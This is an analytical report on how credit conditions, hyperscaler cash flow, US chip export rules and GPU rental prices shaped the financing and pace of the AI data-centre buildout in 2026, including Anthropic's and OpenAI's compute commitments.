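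Two quiet months also look minor against sales for the rest of the year. By late October, developers and neoclouds had sold $37 billion of junk bonds for American data centres, more than four times the total for 2025, according to MATR's *Nearly 50% Of 2026 Data Center Bonds Are Junk Bonds. Here's Why* (2026). The slowdown is clearer in bonds backed by rents or mortgages. American sales of these bonds reached $21.9 billion by November 6, up 1.2% on the year before, but sales in the last three months of that period were down 19.9%.

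### Dearer money and refused money

Hyperscalers are paying more to borrow but are still borrowing as much as they want. In September Goldman Sachs forecast that they would issue $420 billion of bonds in 2027, 68% more than the $250 billion it then expected for 2026. By mid-November they had already issued $296 billion in 2026, and Goldman raised its 2027 forecast to $440 billion. The French bank BNP Paribas expects $400 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *BNP says AI borrowing will end the credit bull market*). These figures are gross, so they include bonds that only replace old ones. The forecasts reflect what companies plan to sell, and investors could still refuse to buy, though they have already bought the $296 billion issued in 2026.

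The extra cost hardly matters to companies of this size. Half a percentage point of interest on $440 billion is $2.2 billion a year, or about 0.3% of the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect in 2026. John Queen, who manages bonds at Capital Group, doubted that a company expecting returns of 30% to 50% on AI would care about paying another half point or point.

The average yield on investment-grade technology bonds rose by about 1.4 percentage points in a year, to about 6%. If about half a point of that came from wider spreads, the rest came from higher yields on government bonds, which mostly have nothing to do with AI. The hyperscalers may have contributed a little to those higher yields. Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, said their bond sales were crowding out other borrowers and were one reason Treasury yields had risen.

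A small developer is much less able to absorb higher interest rates. Suppose it borrows $800 million towards a $1 billion building that earns $120 million a year after running costs. At 7% interest, it pays $56 million and keeps $64 million, a 32% return on its own $200 million. At 11%, it keeps $32 million, a 16% return. At 15%, roughly what CoreWeave's bonds yielded in October, interest takes the whole $120 million, so an offer to lend at that rate would have much the same effect as a refusal.

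Developers that have already signed a lease can't raise the rent. Those still negotiating can ask for more, and the tenant can probably afford it. At Epoch AI's typical prices, a one-gigawatt site needs about $14 billion for everything except the computing hardware. If the developer borrows 80% of that, four extra points of interest add about $450 million a year, or 5% of the site's $8.5 billion yearly cost. If lenders charged the same extra on the hardware, the total increase would be about $1.4 billion, or 17%. A frontier AI company that badly needs computing would probably pay the 5% and might well pay the 17%. Connor Minnaar, a bond investor at Manulife, said many companies were racing to open as much capacity as possible, and that the cost of finance came second.

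A higher rate doesn't always overcome a refusal to lend. Stiglitz and Weiss gave one reason, and another is that some investors' portfolios are full. The private equity firm Carlyle has passed on several recent deals to keep its portfolio diverse. Chris Poggi, a finance lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told Reuters that debt investors' books "have become full". At JPMorgan, the loan category that includes data centres has grown from 8% to 12% of commercial property lending in three years, reaching $29 billion. KKR, another private equity firm, is avoiding data centres in remote places because they would be hard to reuse after the lease ended.

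One lender's refusal delays a project only if the others refuse too, and some of these limits will reset. Poggi was talking about how much investors would lend "this year", and many funds start a new budget in January. A bank can also make room for new loans by selling old ones, though this is slow. But lenders will reach their limits again as long as the sector's borrowing grows faster than their capacity to lend.

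### The loans that stalled in Asia

The clearest cases of loans that stopped are in Asia, mainly because of US export rules that took effect on November 19. The rules require a licence to export certain advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the United States considers more likely to let chips through to China. Some companies in Asia that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese firms also need a licence. Banks then had to consider whether a borrower would receive the chips that were supposed to generate the revenue. CFi's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026) and AsiaOne named several of the loans.

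| Borrower | Loan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres, which Bain Capital owns | up to $6.6 billion | banks postponed their checks |
| Zankore, an Indonesian neocloud | up to $3.1 billion | syndication stalled, no money drawn |
| PaleBlueDot, for a site in South Korea | about $600 million | lenders asked whether it needs a licence |
| Aolani, a Singapore neocloud | $480 million | banks asked more questions |
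| Digital Halo | $372 million | one bank dropped out |
| An unnamed data centre in Thailand | $300 million | a private credit fund withdrew |

Together these loans come to about $11.5 billion, a large sum compared with the $36.9 billion that data centres in Asia and the Pacific borrowed between January and December 2. But the loans are at different stages and some may still go ahead, and regional borrowing was 45% higher than in 2025.

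Zankore, which Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, Nokia and Nvidia are developing together, shows how a licence rule can stop a loan. Zankore signed its loan in September, before the rules existed. Lenders including Citigroup, ING, Natixis and United Overseas Bank now want to know whether it can legally use the chips in Indonesia. Lenders could require a licence before releasing the money, and might cancel a signed loan if the licence never came.

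American banks acted before Asian and European ones. Dina (2026) reported on November 18, in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*, that Citigroup and JPMorgan had added a clause to Bridge's draft loan that would let them declare a default if Bridge broke US chip rules. About a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders said then that their own terms had not changed. Less than three weeks later, European and Asian banks were among those questioning Zankore.

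Most of this delay doesn't count as a market brake, because the chips could not leave without a licence even if every bank agreed to lend. Commercial caution lengthens the delay, since a bank may hold off until it knows how Washington will apply the rules. Some of that caution already existed. Barclays judged around the start of September that many Asian banks were struggling to keep up with the growth in data centre lending, according to Posttoday's *สินเชื่อ Data Center เอเชียชนเพดาน* (2026). Singapore's banks are probably not among the most stretched, since data centres make up only about 3% to 5% of lending at the country's three largest, according to Tan's *US chip restrictions could slow AI financing* (2026).

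The loans under review include billions of dollars tied to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which train some of China's leading models. A long delay would therefore affect Chinese AI developers more than American ones.

### Has anyone cancelled a data centre for lack of money?

So far, the specific deals reported to have run into trouble are mostly share and bond sales. Nebius gave up its bond but replaced it. Firmus, an AI cloud company backed by Nvidia, shelved a share sale that would have valued the company at more than $30 billion. JRJ also reported setbacks to share offerings by Elice and Nscale. DayOne, ByteDance's largest data centre supplier, paused its plan to list in the United States, though that followed the chip rules.

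Reuters, Mills and JRJ describe stress in detail, but none names an American data centre whose owner cancelled or postponed it for lack of a loan. At the end of September, market participants told The Information that no major financing had been withdrawn and no syndication had stopped because of weak prices. The closest case to a project on hold is Zankore, whose lenders are waiting for a licence.

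This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a developer that can't get a loan has little reason to announce it and may never start building. A site that failed to get funding in October 2026 would have opened in 2027 or 2028, so the missing capacity won't show up for a year or more. On December 7, Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of neoclouds' capex for 2027 to 2030 by 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion. It blamed high Treasury yields and the weak market for junk bonds, but also delays with power, permits and getting sites running, so only part of the cut is due to finance.

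### Who feels it first

Lenders' caution first affects neoclouds that borrow on their own credit. Gartner, a research firm, predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds will no longer be independent by 2030. Next come developers whose tenant is a neocloud, like the owners of the Richmond site, and then small developers with a strong tenant, like CleanSpark. CleanSpark's bonds probably yielded about a percentage point less than Richmond's in the same month, which roughly measures the benefit of having Meta as the tenant instead of CoreWeave. A banker described the change as a move up in quality. Investors can now earn a good return on safer bonds, so they have less reason to take a chance on a slow project with an inexperienced builder.

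Frontier developers are spread across this range. Google and Meta can borrow cheaply in their own names. Mistral, a French AI developer, borrowed $830 million from seven banks, including BNP Paribas. OpenAI and Anthropic rent many of their sites from companies lower in the range. Nscale and SB Energy, which are developing capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic, both filed to sell shares this autumn, and Nscale is one of those that ran into trouble.

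TeraWulf's site for Anthropic is the best test so far. It will provide 401 megawatts at a former aluminium smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, under 20-year leases worth about $19 billion. TeraWulf is adding about $1 billion of its own money to the $5.25 billion of bonds, and expects to finish by 2028. The total is about $15.6 billion per gigawatt for buildings and power, close to Epoch AI's typical figure. Anthropic's own promise to pay was evidently not enough, so Google will cover its rent until Anthropic has held a strong investment-grade rating for three months, which TeraWulf expects around 2028.

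Such guarantees can support only so much debt, because some investors limit their exposure to any one company. Loren Moran of Wellington Management told Reuters that some institutions were close to those limits once they counted debt that companies back through related vehicles. Tucker Roberts of Citadel Securities expects that the hard part may soon be finding buyers for more debt that relies on the same few guarantors. If so, a Google-backed bond for an Anthropic site will compete with Google's own bonds for space in investors' portfolios.

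## Do the companies that buy the computing hold themselves back?

Google can guarantee Anthropic's rent because lenders trust Google to pay, but in the third quarter of 2026 Google spent more on its own buildout than its business brought in. Landlords, banks and chipmakers all depend on a few buyers like Google. If those buyers chose to slow down, the buildout would slow too, even if everyone else were willing to continue.

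### Spending against cash

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta have nearly tripled their combined capital spending in two years. The table's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the companies' accounts, and the rest come from Fitzgerald.

| Capex, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 | 131 | 79 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 51 | 195–205 |
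| Microsoft | 76 | 118 | about 45 | 170 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 35 | 135–145 |
| Total | about 250 | about 410 | 210 | 720–740 |

Amazon and Alphabet each spent more than twice as much in the third quarter as a year earlier. Microsoft spent slightly less than analysts had expected, but they expect it to spend more than $50 billion in the fourth quarter, according to CFi.

None of the four companies has given a spending figure for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely unless somebody deliberately slows the AI market down. That would be about 37% more than in 2026, after increases of roughly 65% in 2025 and 77% in 2026, so the growth rate would roughly halve even if every company carried out its plans.

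Oracle is smaller and under more financial strain. Its capital spending rose from about $7 billion in the year to May 2024 to $21 billion in the year to May 2025, slightly more than the cash its operations generated. It planned to spend about $50 billion the following year, and in February 2026 it announced that it would raise $45–50 billion from lenders and shareholders.

Operating cash flow is the money a business brings in after its running costs, and free cash flow is what remains after capex. The four larger companies' free cash flow fell from $209 billion in the twelve months to September 2025 to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, while their capex rose from roughly $365 billion to $640 billion. Adding the two gives operating cash flow of about $575 billion in the earlier year and $700 billion in the later one, so the share going to capex rose from 64% to 91%. These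 figures are approximate, partly because companies count some leased equipment as capex before they have paid for it.

Alphabet has gone furthest in spending more cash than its operations bring in. In the third quarter, it spent about $1.21 on capex for every dollar of operating cash flow, which left it with negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion. A European fine and the cost of stocking up on chip systems for sale explain part of the shortfall. Amazon and Meta also had negative free cash flow in the quarter.

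If operating cash flow keeps growing by about 22% a year, the four companies will have around $900 billion in 2027. Spending $1 trillion would leave them about $100 billion short before any dividends. They could easily borrow that much, since Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to sell $440 billion of bonds that year. A shortage of cash is therefore unlikely to stop them in 2027, but they will depend more on what investors think of their plans.

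### Microsoft's retreat and return

The clearest case of a hyperscaler cutting back is Microsoft in early 2025. In February, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts with at least two landlords. In March, they said it had abandoned about 2 gigawatts of projects in the United States and Europe, mostly because it had decided not to supply more computing for training OpenAI's models. Microsoft's capital spending dipped from $22.6 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $21.4 billion in the next one.

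The pause didn't last. By October 2025 Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, was telling investors the company would be short of capacity until at least the middle of 2026. It had begun renting capacity from neoclouds, including Nebius, and its quarterly capital expenditure reached $37.5 billion by the end of the year. It now also owns an expansion at Abilene, the campus it had turned down.

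Microsoft's pause in signing leases had little visible effect on the buildout as a whole. According to TD Cowen, Google and Meta took over some of the capacity that Microsoft gave up. The pause probably hurt Microsoft more than the industry, because a company that stops signing leases for several months runs short of capacity one or two years later. Microsoft blamed its lower 2026 forecast on late deliveries from outside suppliers, and the pause may be part of the reason it relies on them.

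### Do shareholders punish spending?

Shareholders have helped to cut a hyperscaler's spending before. In October 2022 Meta forecast capex of $34–39 billion for 2023, and its shares lost about a quarter of their value in a day. Meta then lowered the forecast and eventually spent about $28 billion. Falling revenue and a redesign of its data centres for AI also contributed to the cut. By 2025 Meta was spending two and a half times as much as in 2023.

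In October 2026 shareholders were unhappy again. 金 (2026), in *AI绑架美股七姐妹*, reported that after the quarterly results shares in the big spenders fell and shares in the thriftier companies rose. Alphabet's shares dropped sharply. Herrera (2026), in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*, reported a similar reaction to Amazon's results, although its cloud business was growing quickly. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told analysts "We can fund this plan" and called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity.

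Those companies gave their forecasts before the shares fell, so their next forecasts, early in 2027, will be the first real test of this pressure. It may have less effect than in 2022. Customers are queuing for computing, and some cloud order books run to 2028, according to *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026). Returns on invested capital fell at all four companies in the third quarter, but the brokers that CFi cites called this a temporary effect of spending ahead of revenue.

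### Spending more carefully without spending less

A company can also reduce its risk without building less, for example by concentrating on assets that it can use soon. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres, parts of which should last up to 40 years. A server for a customer who is already waiting is a safer purchase than a building that opens in two years. But it wears out sooner, so a company that bought $33 billion of servers in one quarter would write off about $5.5 billion of that every year.

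Companies can also lease. Alphabet has $152 billion of leases and similar obligations that have not yet started, on top of $924 billion of future purchase commitments. Those purchase commitments are larger than Anthropic's total, but they equal only about five and a half years of Alphabet's operating cash flow at the third quarter's pace, while Anthropic's commitments equal about 13 years of its revenue.

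Meta has gone further by letting other investors own most of its projects in Louisiana and Texas. Under the terms it announced for Louisiana in 2025, Meta's first lease lasts only four years, but Meta guaranteed part of the site's value for much longer. If Meta left early and the site lost too much value, it would have to pay some of the difference. This makes leaving cheaper for Meta than if it owned the whole site, and exposes lenders more to Meta's decision whether to stay.

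Leases and partnerships mostly change who loses money if demand is lower than expected, and they don't reduce the number of data centres. A fall in a hyperscaler's own capital spending could therefore simply mean that someone else is paying.

### Amodei's arithmetic

A frontier developer has no advertising or shopping business to fall back on, so the timing of its purchases matters more. Amodei explained why in a February 2026 interview with technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel had asked why Anthropic didn't buy far more computing if Amodei really expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners within a few years.

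Amodei was confident about the technology but less sure how quickly customers would pay for it. Anthropic had about $10 billion of annualised revenue at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. If that continued, revenue would reach $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Because data centres take a year or two to arrange, Anthropic would have to order the computing for 2027 long before it knew whether the growth would continue. A supplier would want a contract of about five years, so an order for $1 trillion of computing a year would be worth $5 trillion.

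The table shows what would happen at the end of 2027 if Anthropic had bought $1 trillion of computing a year, or $300 billion, a figure Amodei also mentioned. It leaves out salaries and all other costs.

| Growth in 2026 and 2027 | Revenue a year | Shortfall with $1 trillion of computing | Shortfall with $300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold each year | $1 trillion | none | none |
| Slightly slower | $800 billion | $200 billion | none |
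| Fivefold each year | $250 billion | $750 billion | $50 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion | $200 billion |

In the last case, Amodei would have been wrong only about the date, but Anthropic would still owe $900 billion more than it earned in one year. That is more than the combined operating cash flow of the four largest hyperscalers, so nobody could rescue it. Anthropic could survive buying $300 billion of computing a year in most cases, though in the best case it would have to turn away most of its customers.

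Amodei also gave Patel a simplified model of the industry. A company spends $100 billion a year on computing and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. It uses the other half to train new models and makes a $50 billion profit. If demand is a third lower than expected, the profit disappears, but the company has more computing for training. If demand is 50% higher than expected, profit rises to $125 billion, but only a quarter of the computing is left for training. In this model, a developer that buys too little computing makes more money for a while but does less research.

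On these numbers, each dollar spent on computing brings in $1.50 of revenue, a margin of one third. By the newsvendor rule, a company that cared only about its average profit would buy enough computing to meet the 33rd percentile of demand. Amodei plans for closer to the 10th percentile. The extra caution makes sense if Anthropic would lose its share of later profits by going bankrupt. The newsvendor rule leaves out that loss because it covers only a single day of sales.

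#### Patel's objection

Patel was not convinced. He said a company with the equivalent of a country of geniuses in a data centre wouldn't need to wait for slow customers, because the AI systems could start their own companies, or do AI research and improve themselves. He also said Anthropic would fall behind if a rival bought $1 trillion a year of computing.

Amodei replied that the rival might go bankrupt first. He also thought extra computing for research brings diminishing returns. Raising training's share of the budget from 50% to 70% would make the next model only 1.4 times larger, and the money might be better spent on serving customers or paying engineers.

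This answer depends on how steeply the returns diminish, and they might not if AI does its own research, as Patel pointed out. Amodei agreed with him about the industry as a whole. He estimated that it would build 10–15 gigawatts in 2026 and that the amount would about triple each year, reaching perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his cost of $10–15 billion a year for each gigawatt, that comes to $3–4.5 trillion a year. He expected the industry to buy on this scale, though he argued against one company betting everything on a date.

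### When Anthropic bought too little

Demand in early 2026 far exceeded Anthropic's plans. VentureBeat quoted Amodei telling developers in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth a year "and yet we saw 80x". Both are annual rates, and the surge had lasted one quarter. Over three months, tenfold annual growth multiplies sales by about 1.8, and 80-fold growth by about 3. Anthropic therefore ended the quarter with demand roughly two-thirds above its plan, and no data centre could have been built in time to meet it.

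Anthropic rented what computing it could find, mostly from a rival. Between May and October it signed deals for up to $120.5 billion of computing from Elon Musk's SpaceX through 2029, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. SpaceX's prospectus describes one agreement at $1.25 billion a month that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Three years of that would cost $45 billion, but the notice period means Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time. The drawback is that Anthropic could also lose the computing on 90 days' notice.

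Flexible computing is expensive. Anthropic lost $567 million on its operations in the third quarter, after making $974 million in the second. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of short-term computing, which "currently costs significantly more" than computing under long contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It also took a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Short-term deals made up about half of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure that quarter. If they cost 50% more than long contracts would have, which is only a guess, the premium was about $1.7 billion, and Anthropic would have made a profit without it.

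That is a cost, but a small one for a company with $17 billion of quarterly revenue. Renting also depended on SpaceX having built more than it needed. If every developer had been as careful as Anthropic, there might have been no spare computing to rent.

Later growth was more consistent with Amodei's caution. Revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, equivalent to growing about 4.7-fold in a year, which is close to the fivefold growth in his example. If that pace continued, Anthropic would be earning roughly $120 billion a year by the end of 2026 and $565 billion a year by the end of 2027. So it bought too little computing for 2026, but if it had bought $1 trillion a year of computing for 2027, its revenue would have fallen more than $400 billion short of the cost.

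### How exposed is Anthropic now?

Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments, up from $895.4 billion in its November 2 filing, may be more cautious than they look, because only about half, $451.6 billion, is due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes. After the $70.7 billion due in the first twelve months, that leaves an average of about $117 billion a year. If computing stayed at 58% of revenue, as in the third quarter, Anthropic would have to triple its revenue to about $200 billion a year within a few years. Its revenue has already grown 12-fold in a single year.

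Suppose instead that growth stopped, with revenue stuck at $68 billion a year and other costs at about $22 billion. Anthropic would lose around $25 billion in the first year and about $70 billion a year after that. It had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Anthropic (2026) announced that it sold about 956 million shares in November at $83 each, raising about $79 billion before fees. Together, these funds would last until about the middle of 2030. So Amodei was right that things would have to go "pretty badly" before Anthropic was in trouble, as long as prices don't collapse. Price cuts and discounts had already reduced its third-quarter revenue growth by about $600 million.

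Some of the commitments may also never take effect. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion came with termination rights or conditions, such as a partner first raising the money, finishing the site or getting a permit. But the total also excludes another $150–175 billion of estimated payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

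The large cloud contracts are harder to escape. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), which draws on a public deal tracker, lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable. Anthropic can end its deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. It can also drop parts of the Microsoft deal if Microsoft never delivers them.

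Anthropic has arranged some of its computing so that others take much of the risk. A separate company bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would be the first to take losses.

### OpenAI's changing total

OpenAI has cut its spending plans and then raised them. In late 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors to expect around $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The shorter period explains part of the drop. In July the figure rose to $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026), and a presentation to investors that month gave $856 billion, according to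 *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The presentation also lowered the forecast of OpenAI's cash burn to $278 billion, so OpenAI evidently expected its income to rise by more than its computing bill.

The signed contracts come to less than these plans. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, estimated in November that OpenAI's known deals would cost $614 billion by 2030 and peak at $184 billion in 2031, according to 杨 (2026), *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. The largest deals are with Oracle, at about $300 billion, Microsoft, at $250 billion, and Amazon, at $138 billion. If the July presentation covers the same years, OpenAI could drop more than a quarter of its plan without breaking any contract that Moerdler counted.

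It is unclear how easily OpenAI could leave those contracts. It has not filed to sell shares, so it hasn't had to publish the terms, and AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of its $730.4 billion in contracts. Moerdler thinks the large cloud companies face little near-term risk from these deals. He worries more about specialist suppliers that depend on expensive loans and would suffer once computing is no longer scarce.

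OpenAI's partners have shown more restraint than OpenAI. Nvidia had considered guaranteeing as much as $250 billion for an OpenAI data centre project in Ohio. By August it had reduced its initial commitment to less than $120 billion, according to *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026).

### Is building too little the greater risk?

Many of the buyers worry more about investing too little than too much. Sundar Pichai, who runs Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in being late to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

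Buying a lot of computing is a reasonable bet for Alphabet and Meta. If demand for AI disappointed, they could use much of the spare computing for search, advertising or cloud customers, and write off the rest against large profits. They would also fear losing their main business to a competitor with better AI. A developer like Anthropic has the same fear but lacks the other businesses and large profits to absorb a loss, which is why Amodei can agree about where the technology is going and still buy less.

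Competition can push companies to spend more than any of them would like. For example, two developers might each choose between buying $100 billion and $200 billion of computing, in a market worth $400 billion. If both buy the same amount, they split the market, and each makes a profit of $100 billion at the smaller amount or nothing at the larger. If only one buys more, it has better models and sells $320 billion, so it makes $120 billion while the other loses $20 billion. Each developer is better off buying more whatever the other does, so both do, and neither makes any money. If the market then turned out to be worth only $300 billion, each would lose $50 billion.

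A developer that could not survive that loss might still hold back, as Anthropic did. But its caution wouldn't make the other developer more careful, and might even reassure it that spending would pay off.

So far, events have supported the worry about building too little. Microsoft paused and ran short of computing within a year. Anthropic planned for tenfold growth but still had to rent computing from Musk at a high price. OpenAI lowered its target in February but raised the new one by at least a quarter by July. In October 2026 the hyperscalers' spending forecasts for the year were about $90 billion higher than in January, and Microsoft made the only recent cut, because of late deliveries.

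But all of that happened while demand was rising, and building too much hurts companies only when demand falls short. Telecom companies would have passed the same test in 1999. The record so far is therefore better evidence of how buyers behave in a boom than of which mistake is worse.

Competition overrides caution only as long as somebody provides the money. The hyperscalers have mostly used their own money, nearly all of which is now committed, while the developers rely on investors who have started to bargain. 吕 wrote that by early November OpenAI had reportedly lowered the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and that some investors were valuing Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion instead of the $2 trillion they had expected. Anthropic also warned in its filing that some of its partners borrow to build, and that if lenders tightened credit, it could get its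 computing late, get less of it or pay more for it.

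## Which limit binds, and how much has it slowed the buildout?

Tighter credit makes computing scarcer only if money is the binding constraint. Shortages of chips, power and money affect the market differently, which gives a rough test of which one is binding.

| What is scarce | Rents for AI chips | New chip orders | Chips already delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | rise | exceed what factories can make | go into use quickly |
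| Power or finished buildings | rise | hold up at first, then fall | wait in storage |
| Money, because customers spend less on AI | fall | fall | stand idle or earn little |
| Money, because lenders refuse | rise | fall | go into use quickly |

Money needs two rows because weak customer spending and a shortage of financing move rents in opposite directions. When customers spend less, chip owners compete for them and rents fall. When customers want more computing but lenders won't finance new sites, nobody adds capacity, and the owners of existing chips can charge more. Falling rents are a clear sign of weak demand, but rising rents fit the other three cases, which can be told apart only by checking order books and warehouses.

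### Late 2025 to May 2026

AI chips were fairly easy to rent in late 2025. Tunguz (2026), an investor who follows rental prices, found that Nvidia's new B200 chip cost only $0.28 an hour more than the older H200 that November, because so much new supply had arrived. A one-year contract for the still older H100 cost $1.70 an hour in October, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a report by a chip research firm. (GPU, short for graphics processing unit, is the usual name for Nvidia's AI chips.)

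Chip production was nevertheless at its limit. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that packaging and fast memory, not the processors themselves, held back the output of AI chips in 2025. More processors would not have helped that year without more packaging, which TSMC also does, and more memory, which it doesn't make.

By March 2026 the H100 contract cost $2.35, almost 40% more than in October. Most people in the market had expected the price to fall, since newer chips do the same work more cheaply. SemiAnalysis sells price data and arranges rentals, so it benefits from a shortage, but the details it reported are hard to explain without one. Customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates agreed two or three years earlier. When the firm looked for just 64 chips, half the providers it asked had none, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.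 Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded in April that even record capex was not enough to meet demand for computing.

Memory was part of the cause. In the first quarter, contract prices for two common types were on track to reach about four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised their prices by much more than their costs had risen, and some operators delayed or abandoned new sites that would no longer earn enough. Money was the limit for these operators, although no lender had changed its mind. The market as a whole clearly had a chip shortage in the first five months of 2026.

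### June to December 2026

Rents stopped rising in the summer. An index from the data firm Ornn peaked at $2.94 an hour for the H100 on May 25 and then slipped by 3% to 9%, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026). In mid-October, after credit had started to tighten, an index of actual deals with neoclouds stood at $2.74. The median advertised price was $3.53, but it came from only 36 listings (EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)). The indices don't measure quite the same thing, but taken at face value, they put the H100 about 7% below its May peak and about 60% above its price a year earlier.

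Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracked posted prices at 75 providers and found that newer chips held their prices better. The median for the newest group rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, partly because better models kept joining the group. Over the same period, the median rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips from 2020 to 2023 and fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older ones. The fall in the price of the oldest chips may reflect a shortage of power and space, because an operator with a fixed amount of electricity will fill its building with the chips that do the most work per watt.

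Rents did not collapse after the market scare in early November either. In the last full week of that month, rents rose for the H100, H200 and B200 and fell only for the B300, the most expensive of the four, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). One week's movements are weak evidence of a trend, but customers were clearly still paying.

Chip orders had not fallen either. 张 reported that TSMC expected fourth-quarter sales of $52.3–54.3 billion, about 14% more than in the third quarter and 6% more than analysts had forecast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the total computing power of the Google TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. But the factories were filling orders placed months earlier, so if a lender refused a neocloud a loan in October, the effect on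 chip sales would not appear until 2027.

### Chips without power

The best evidence of a power limit concerns Amazon. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) described allegations that the company was receiving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks every month, although some sites had no electricity for them. Later in October, Sunil (2026) valued the idle servers at $5 billion in *Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses*.

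Epoch AI puts the typical cost of hardware at $30 billion per gigawatt, so $5 billion of servers would need about 170 megawatts. Even if only half of Amazon's third-quarter capex went on servers, $5 billion is less than two weeks of purchases, and a company buying at that speed will always have some hardware waiting. Amazon did have a problem at certain sites, but the reported stockpile is too small to show that power was limiting the whole industry.

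The normal gap between delivery and use is far larger. By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of them were running if installation took one quarter, and 12 million if it took two. One more quarter of delay across the industry would have kept another fifth of that total out of use. CoreWeave needed about three months to install its hardware in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year, so the gap was shrinking at a company that had buildings with power.

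A slow-growing input limits the buildout only once its spare capacity has run out, which happens at different times in different places. Some analysts instead look for the binding constraint by comparing growth rates. A Stanford course page assumes that the supply of computing grows only as fast as its slowest-growing input, and picks energy because energy capacity grows by just 15% a year. But the world's AI computing capacity grew about 2.6-fold in the past year, so energy can't have limited it in that way.

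In the autumn of 2026, chips were still the main limit on the buildout as a whole. Power had become the limit at some sites, and money had become the limit for borrowers with weak credit.

### Epoch AI's lead-time estimate

Those indicators cover a single year. In 2025 Epoch AI tried to estimate how much the same limits would slow OpenAI over the following decade. OpenAI's compute stock, meaning all the AI computing capacity it has at a given time, was then worth a little over $15 billion, and its annual spending on computing had grown about 2.2-fold in a year. At that pace its compute stock would be worth $1 trillion in about 2030.

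Epoch AI then allowed for lead times, which it expects to lengthen by about a year with every tenfold increase in computing. With lead times included, spending would reach the trillion-dollar mark in about 2035, and growth over the decade would average only about 1.5-fold a year. The table gives its estimates and shows what takes most of the time.

| Next thing the developer has to do | Compute investment | Lead time | Where the time goes |
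|---|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none | a reservation made hours or days ahead |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months | negotiation and delivery |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years | construction |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | construction, partly in parallel |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years | 12–18 months for machines, then installation |
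| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years | about 3 years of construction, plus permits and preparation |

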